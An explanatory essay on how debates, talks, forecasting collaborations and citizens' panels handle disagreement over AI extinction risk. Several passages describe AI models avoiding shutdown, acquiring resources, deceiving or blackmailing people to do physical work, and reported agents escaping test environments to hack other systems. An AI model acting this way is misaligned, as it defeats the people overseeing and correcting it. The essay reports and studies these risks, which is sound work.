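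With only two options, undecided people also had to pick a side. An American debate series offered a third option, "undecided", when it debated the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 29% of that audience began undecided, nearly as many as the 30% who supported the motion. In Toronto, 92% of the audience were open to persuasion, which suggests that many of them weren't sure either.

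Von Wendt made a table of the four debaters' positions and entered Bengio's probability of an existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt knows the subject and took notes, so if he confused the two probabilities, many people in the hall probably did too.

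### How the sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote the most useful analysis of the debate a few days later. He listed five ways the two sides failed to answer each other.

One question was whether an estimate of the risk should take into account the work people will do to prevent a disaster. LeCun held that AI poses no existential risk because engineers will make it safe. Bengio and Tegmark held that people have to admit the risk so that engineers will make it safe. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city, where an outside observer can say that fires rarely spread from street to street, but the fire chief, whose work stops them from spreading, has to treat fire as an extremely serious problem. The observer and the chief could agree on every fact about fires, and someone who agreed with both would not know how to vote.

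The debaters also kept digressing into when advanced AI might arrive. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and saw large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as evidence for this. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but thought language models were a dead end. Mitchell did not expect such AI in the foreseeable future. The motion mentioned neither dates nor language models, and Byrnes remarks that nobody would hesitate to call a giant meteor an existential threat even if it were due in 2123.

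All four debaters and the moderator shifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Byrnes's own position shows that the two questions are separate. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but he was weakly against a proposed ban on training large models. The science court's rule against policy claims would have prevented the shift to policy. A citizens' panel will eventually have to discuss policy, but it could first finish discussing whether the risk exists.

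Mitchell also changed the subject when she argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this argument assumes the motion is false. If the chance of extinction is above 10%, it deserves attention even if other problems then get less, and if the chance is nearly zero, there is nothing to be distracted by. His objection is mostly right, though Mitchell could reply that attention is limited and that overstating a small risk does harm whatever the exact figure. Byrnes also complains that both sides chose words partly for the feelings they would arouse, which he thinks probably helps a speaker win a debate but is a bad way to find the truth.

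### The cruxes that stayed off the stage

Byrnes then tried to work out what would have changed the opponents' minds. He thought LeCun's optimism came mainly from believing that he knew, in outline, how to build human-level AI that would stay obedient. Byrnes thought LeCun's design would fail and produce machines that pursued their own interests. Some of LeCun's other arguments depend on the design working. For example, LeCun said that good people would use more powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, which won't work if nobody can make a powerful AI obey.

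LeCun's interview partly supports this. Asked which of his opponents' arguments he took most seriously, he named the question of how to design AI for safety. He said he was not worried because he had a potential solution, though nobody had built it and so nobody knew whether it worked. An audience would have learned a lot from hearing someone press him on this.

But the design may not have been his crux. Earlier in the same interview, he said that if people found they couldn't build such AI safely, they wouldn't build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which engineers considered in the 1950s and abandoned. So he could have learned that his design was hopeless and still opposed the motion. Tegmark said in his interview that commercial pressure had already led companies to disregard safety rules that researchers had recommended for years. The two men may have disagreed more deeply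 about whether companies would stop than about any technical point, and citizens can judge that question better than they can judge a machine's design.

For Mitchell, Byrnes listed four claims he would have tried to persuade her of:

1. Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
2. Thirty years still counts as the foreseeable future, as it does when people discuss climate change or plan cities.
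3. A machine could have common sense about facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, without any about right and wrong.
4. Something can be an existential risk even if no tested mathematical model predicts it.

He illustrates the last claim by imagining that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. There would be no data from which to calculate the danger, but it would still be foolish to call it negligible. The example is a good reply to anyone who demands a validated model before worrying, but it doesn't show how large the risk from AI is. A sceptic could also fairly answer that the astronomers can at least see the ships.

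These are one man's guesses about two people he disagreed with, and neither confirmed the list. He offered no such list for Bengio or Tegmark, though other viewers could have started one. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark never gave a credible account of how AI would cause extinction. When Griffiths asked Tegmark which opposing argument he found strongest, Tegmark didn't name one and instead said it was encouraging that more researchers and company heads now took the danger seriously.

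Before the debate, Griffiths did ask LeCun for a crux, namely what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun explained why he disagreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio and had recently become worried, but he never said what would change his own mind. No opponent was in the room to follow up. Forecasters and AI experts who later searched for their cruxes together had weeks, but a moderator with 40 minutes could still have asked each debater one such question.

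### One speaker at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI risk. He talked for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and AI safety researchers. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from what humans have written.

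*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that the audience took twice. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if nobody outside the companies does much to stop them. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both.

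The average estimate among those 89, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That rise looks much larger because the median is the range the middle person chose, so it can only jump from one range to the next. Most people (54) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The Toronto organisers couldn't supply such counts, which here rule out the explanation that equal numbers moved each way.

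The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but the fall among experts comes from two people. The main pattern is much firmer. It could arise because people who have already read the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. It could also arise if newcomers were easier to mislead, and the survey doesn't show which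 explanation is right.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people with a little familiarity with the subject. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. That interpretation is generous, because in Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who heard a single AI adviser also grew more confident while becoming slightly less accurate. Newcomers who hear an hour of argument mostly from one side should perhaps end up less sure, since they now know how much they haven't heard.

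### How far to trust the Harvard figures

The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and the speaker has spent years arguing for the conclusion the audience moved towards. They acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the share of the matched group who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% before the talk and rose to 96% afterwards. People may also have felt expected to report more worry after such a talk, even anonymously.

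The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour discussing AI among themselves. The researchers also asked about earlier familiarity only in the second survey. People who were surprised by the talk may have then underestimated how much they had known before it, which would exaggerate the link between being new to the subject and changing one's mind.

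The survey didn't ask what the audience thought experts believed. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers had answered almost the same question, but without the condition that nobody interferes. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The Harvard audience started far above those figures and moved further away. The audience may have been right to differ, because the condition raises the risk and AI had advanced a great deal since then. But a citizens' panel in the same position should know that its estimate is far from the typical researcher's, and why.

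### Why the two events don't compare

The debate had an opposing side and the Harvard talk didn't, but nearly everything else differed too, including the speakers. The Toronto audience bought tickets to a debate and voted yes or no on a motion that stated no probability, in the first months after the release of GPT-4. Nearly three years later, the Harvard audience came to hear an author and gave a conditional probability. The Toronto figures compare two groups that may have included different people, while the Harvard figures come from the same 89 people.

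A moderator who raises objections also does a different job from an opponent. Kestin could raise the point about language models and listen to the answer, whereas LeCun would have told the audience why he thought the answer was wrong. This difference could matter a lot or hardly at all, and it is the one an organiser would most like to measure.

More recent debates haven't filled the gap. In June 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira defended the claim that AI will probably cause human extinction against a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley. According to Shapira's *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, the audience voted on when to replace one challenger with the next, so the votes don't show what listeners believed about the claim.

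Some of the people best placed to hold a measured debate doubt its value. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk seriously, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical, to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are confrontational and aren't aimed at finding the truth. Alexander (2026) agreed with that criticism in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Both men may be right about what happens on stage, but an experiment could test whether an audience learns less from a debate than from one speaker.

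### An experiment that could compare them

The researchers would need one speaker who thinks extinction likely and one who thinks it very unlikely, and would use the same two people throughout. They would recruit members of the public without mentioning the topic, as the Scottish organisers did, and assign them at random to four groups:

1. The first group hears the worried speaker, with a moderator who raises counterarguments.
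2. The second hears the sceptical speaker, with the same moderator.
3. The third hears both speakers debate for the same total time.
4. The fourth hears a talk of equal length on something unrelated.

People would be most tempted to leave out the second group. If the sceptic alone lowers estimates by as much as the worried speaker alone raises them, the Harvard result mainly shows that audiences shift their views towards those of whoever is speaking. If only one of the two changes the audience's estimates, the cause might be the evidence or the speaker, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with several other pairs of speakers.

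Everyone would answer the same questions before the event, straight afterwards and a month later, and the researchers would link each person's answers. They should ask for the probability of extinction, separately for the probability of existential catastrophe, and for a vote on the Munk motion, with an undecided option. This would show for the first time how changes in people's probabilities relate to changes in their votes.

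Those questions measure persuasion. To measure understanding, the researchers could ask listeners what would change each speaker's mind, and compare the answers with what the speakers had said privately. Listeners could also estimate how many AI researchers in a hundred put the risk above 10%, and say how much they think AI researchers agree. The false-balance experiments suggest that the group hearing the debate might be worse at judging this agreement.

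The experiment needn't be very large. At Harvard, the people who changed their answer moved by about 25 points on average. If new participants behaved similarly, the researchers would need roughly 110 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of six points. They would need more if everyone in a group sat in the same hall, because a good joke or a hostile question could affect the whole audience. Showing recordings to many small groups would avoid this problem, but recordings would lose some of a live debate's persuasiveness.

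The researchers should also expect fewer newcomers than Kestin and Soares might have found in a typical crowd, because many recruits will have heard some version of the argument by now. In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Before the event, the researchers should ask recruits how much they have heard and make sure each group includes enough people who have heard very little.

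## Forecasters and AI experts searching for their cruxes

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI spent eight weeks trying to find out together what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what divides them and what evidence would settle it. The speakers at the Munk Debate, held shortly afterwards, had only one evening, and nobody found out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gave a full account of the project in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

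### The tournament that came first

The project grew out of a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. By Hadshar's count, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

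Some readers blamed the set-up. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The 2023 project was partly a test of this complaint.

It was also an attempt to get round a problem that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described. Tournaments score forecasts against what happens, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades. So the institute asked participants to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100.

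### Eight weeks of argument

The institute chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the other side, it wanted 11 people who put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

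Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. The sceptics also read a set of articles on the risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these questions and about an hour on each of four others.

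By the end, the two groups seem to have understood each other. When asked for the three best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted arguments with little evidence behind them. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the similarity of the lists themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But since both groups could state the other side's case this well, it seems unlikely that they disagree mainly because they haven't heard it.

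Understanding each other barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had started to take the subject seriously. The project had no control group, so even the five-point fall may have been mostly due to other causes.

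The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a few billion people alive wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to think such a takeover more likely. The question put to the Harvard audience would have included that outcome, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

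### How to measure a crux

People asked what would change their minds tend to name dramatic events. A sceptic may sincerely say he would worry if an AI system killed 100,000 people. But if he is nearly sure this won't happen by 2030, he doesn't expect to learn much from waiting to see. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each possible change of mind by how likely the person thought the event was.

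They illustrate this with someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to fit together, because the average of her possible future forecasts must equal her present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the event happens, her estimate would fall by three-quarters, but there is a four-in-five chance that it won't happen and her estimate will move by less than five points.

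The value of information is how much she expects to gain in accuracy from learning whether the event happened. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability she gave to what actually happened. If her forecast moves from p to q, and q is the right probability, her expected gain is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

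With natural logarithms, the fall to 6.2% is worth 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% is worth 0.006. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these average 0.029, which is the event's value of information. That is about 5% of the 0.562 she would expect to gain from an infallible oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen.

For half of the concerned participants, no question in the set did better than that. For the median sceptic, the best question was worth about 10% as much as certainty. Sceptics had far less uncertainty to resolve, which limits how much they can expect any near-term event to change their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance that it will later reach 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then be above 0.1%.

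A question can be valuable to one person without bringing two people closer to agreement. The value of discrimination measures how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. A negative value means they expect to disagree more.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Such groups test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next most common was the best crux for only seven pairs.

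Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

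If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They expect to converge because both think it more likely that evaluators will find nothing, in which case Yael would relax a little. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's odds into a 22% chance of a finding, and calculate that the expected gap is 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than now. (A plain weighted average gives 21.7 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

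The best crux that 22 people found in two months would, on average, remove about one point of a 23-point disagreement. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that they would.

Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one group. Concerned participants wanted to know whether researchers would work out, in principle, how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend. If researchers did, the median concerned forecast would drop to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technologies capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI system would swing an election on its own initiative.

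Several favourite topics of public debate had no bearing on the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow unusually fast before 2030, whether AI systems would write successful apps and academic articles, and whether the US government would require testing before companies release new models. Clumsy wording may explain some of this. But a hearing could easily spend an afternoon on economic growth without discussing anything that would change an expert's estimate.

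### What divided them

Both groups expected very capable AI but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The first difference was timing. Participants estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics thought that the last few per cent of human tasks might take much longer to automate than the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that an AI system would need capable robots to gain power over the physical world. They also expected people to adopt AI slowly. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development, and that it could get people to do its physical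 work by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI system would have. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give a system reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no demonstration that it would. They said a system might be indifferent to humans, or might learn human values from the human writing it trains on. The concerned participants' median probability of AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%.

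Sceptics put much weight on the difficulty of killing everyone, including people in remote places. To see how much of the gap between the groups this explained, the institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Sceptics found this more likely than a full existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far apart, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

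The fourth difference was over how society would respond. Sceptics expected people to notice danger and react to it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. Concerned participants thought that companies and governments had strong incentives to press ahead, and that AI laboratories were already neglecting simple precautions.

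These disagreements rested on another, about how far to trust an argument with many steps. A participant called Teshi noticed that the two groups were multiplying different chains of probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sceptic thinks five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each a one-in-four chance, assuming the earlier ones have gone wrong. Her estimate of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned researcher thinks three things must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance. His estimate of survival is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. Neither gives an extreme probability for any single step, but the gap between their final estimates is roughly the gap between the two groups.

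More evidence about one of the steps would help only a little, because the two groups would first have to agree on whether survival or extinction is the outcome that needs explaining. Sceptics started from the facts that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both are reasonable places to start, and no experiment due by 2030 will show which is better.

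### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The new list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, as long as AI was responsible. The groups' median forecasts for at least one of these were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
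| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the thousand years, then, sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at about 30% and concerned participants at about 40%. (The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Sceptics may have had in mind the miserable futures with billions of survivors that the wider list includes, so the result doesn't show that the groups mostly agreed about extinction and differed only on the date. Nor does anyone have a track record of forecasting the year 3000. Still, the result suggests that many sceptics didn't think AI was safe, although a listener who heard that they put the risk at 0.12% would probably assume they did. One said that a 1% risk is high, and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Two witnesses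 could therefore be far apart on the probability of extinction and still agree about what governments should do.

### How much the result can bear

The groups may have had real cruxes that nobody can test soon. If people disagree about what happens after AI far surpasses humans, they can't learn much from events before 2030. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the small value of each question doesn't prove it. Participants considered events one at a time, and several surprises together might change their views a lot. They may also have missed a better question.

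The two groups were stubborn partly because the institute chose people from opposite ends of the debate, as lawyers do. The median AI expert in the earlier tournament, at 3%, was between them, and nine of the 11 sceptics weren't AI specialists. The figures of 0.12% and 20% are therefore weak evidence of how expert opinion is distributed. With 11 people on each side, the ranking of most of the questions was also largely due to chance, although the best few held up when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants.

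A third possibility is that people defer to their peers. Among the questions to be settled by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved theirs. The median sceptic would not react at all if those researchers did so. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. That is probably right for many participants, though the pattern may look tribal. Either way, a survey of the experts one group trusts most won't sway the other group.

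The most awkward problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. The institute asked one question twice, about whether AI systems would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was lower than their forecast without any disasters, perhaps because they had thought about how governments would respond. Some concerned participants also predicted that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but lowered those estimates when politicians began to pay attention. An expert who names a crux on the spot in front of an audience is unlikely to be more reliable than these participants were.

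The failure to converge is less surprising when compared with other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects the experiences of scholars who took part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which the 22 participants in the AI project could not.

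### What has happened since 2023

For one of the 2030 questions, participants forecast whether AI would solve any of a list of famous mathematical problems. In November 2026, mathematicians using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. For the question to be formally resolved, a panel would still have to confirm that the AI supplied the key ideas. The median concerned participant had given AI a 10% chance of solving a listed problem and the median sceptic 20%, so the sceptics did better.

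But neither group had thought it would matter much. The concerned participants' median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. A witness who cited the Riemann proof as evidence of approaching extinction would be relying on something both groups had largely dismissed. But they had considered it for only ten minutes, and the question didn't distinguish a proof in 2026 from one in 2030.

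The question about the five safety researchers looks likely to resolve as "no". They include Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, and Paul Christiano, who said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. If neither has halved his estimate, a "yes" would require all three of the others to have done so. By the participants' own account, a "no" should leave the concerned group somewhat more worried and the sceptics unmoved, which would widen the gap between them.

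Recent events also bear on the best shared crux, but they don't settle it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases are close to what sceptics wanted to see before they worried. They would count, however, only if an evaluator concluded that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in real conditions. Another question was whether a developer would disable an expensive system after it sought power, with unprompted hacking included as an example of power-seeking. The answer depends on what the companies did with the models afterwards.

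AI has generally advanced faster than the forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up showed that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that later occurred. This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption that things change slowly, but weaker evidence against their other arguments, since they already expected very capable AI this century and doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to.

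The published forecasts date from the spring of 2023, so they can't show whether either group has changed its mind since. Asking the same 22 people again would take little effort, and would also show whether they reacted to events as they had said they would.

### The same dispute in podcast interviews

The collaboration needed months of work from people willing to talk to their opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) instead tried to locate the disagreement from existing interviews, using AI language models to analyse what guests had said about AI risk on the podcast of Lex Fridman, who interviews many scientists and technology executives. The latest version, revised in September 2026, covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026.

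The models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled them as claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or values. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. The two conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 pairs. Koçak and colleagues counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the pair's other differences were settled.

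| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but they disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics at the Munk Debate, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system, both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks earlier technologies are a poor guide, because people could recover from their mistakes with those and couldn't recover from extinction.

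Koçak and colleagues point out that the forecasting project also found little conflict over values. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the project asked for the probability of a catastrophe, and how bad someone thinks extinction would be has no direct bearing on how likely it is. The podcast guests could argue about anything, and their disagreements over whether AI companions are good for people did seem to involve values and definitions more, although the sample was too small to be sure. So the method can probably detect a conflict over values where there is one.

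The method has weaknesses that matter more for a hearing. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to supply. The premises guests most often left unstated were values. Fridman also chose the guests, so counting their arguments doesn't show how common each view is among experts.

Two people's premises can also contradict each other without the contradiction being a crux for either of them. LeCun's design for obedient AI, for instance, may not have been his crux at the Munk Debate. To find out, someone would have to ask the speakers. An organiser could still use this kind of analysis to prepare for a hearing, by running it on the witnesses' past interviews and then asking them privately about the main contradictions.

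## A citizens' hearing on AI extinction, worked through

In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, called for a worldwide citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the companies and the American and Chinese governments to hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but one who suspects the others of leaving will chase a hare instead. The hunters need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Landemore and Tang doubt that inspectors hired by the companies could reassure a rival government, so they want citizens independent of both companies and governments to serve as the witness.

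Landemore and Tang have been making similar proposals since *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), which they wrote with Andrew Sorota. In August 2026 Landemore set out a longer plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It starts with a quick online consultation through chatbots and ends with national assemblies and a global one. She would first ask the public about their wishes, such as what AI should never be allowed to do, and people can answer those questions without expert witnesses. But an assembly deciding how far to slow AI down has to weigh delayed benefits against the chance of a disaster, and experts disagree about how big that chance is.

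### What earlier panels on AI heard

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and wrote 20 proposals on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four speakers. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI works and what it requires. Two members of parliament discussed regulation and security, and Olga Baranova of the association CH++ spoke about the transition to AI. Salathé was also one of the organisers, though the citizens rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

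Before the assembly, the centre surveyed 734 residents of the region. It found that 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the share worried about jobs. Yet none of the five issues the assembly chose was about losing control of AI, though the citizens did ask for limits on AI systems making decisions on their own in the preamble to their proposals. The citizens picked the issues themselves, so the omission doesn't show that anyone steered them away from the subject, but the centre describes no session on it.

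The UK People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, during the week of the first international AI Safety Summit. The organisers planned for 12 randomly selected members (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*, 2023). The panel held its own session with four experts: a civil servant, a funder, an academic and a researcher on the future of work (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). They discussed what role companies, universities, government and civil society should play in governing AI. The members later said they had wanted to hear more about the present harms of AI and about practical ways to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, 2023).

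Neither event appears to have presented its citizens with opposing experts on extinction. The deliberative polls in Norway and at Stanford didn't either, since they were about particular uses of AI.

The closest recent example is a hearing for politicians, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned three former AI researchers, along with policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All three researchers warned that humanity may lose control of AI. The company staff couldn't give a number for the worst-case risk, so the council had no company estimate to compare with the warnings. Two of the researchers testified under subpoena, and SpaceXAI was subpoenaed but didn't attend. Citizens' panels can't normally compel anyone to attend, so their organisers would depend on invitations, as the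 science court did in Minnesota.

### What AI experts think

For the best-known survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published at leading AI venues. The median answer to the question that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. The survey also asked three similar questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 10% for one of the four wordings and 5% for the others.

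That survey is more than three years old, and two newer ones cover smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and let them see each other's reasons between rounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that collected separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress.

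| Survey | What the experts estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
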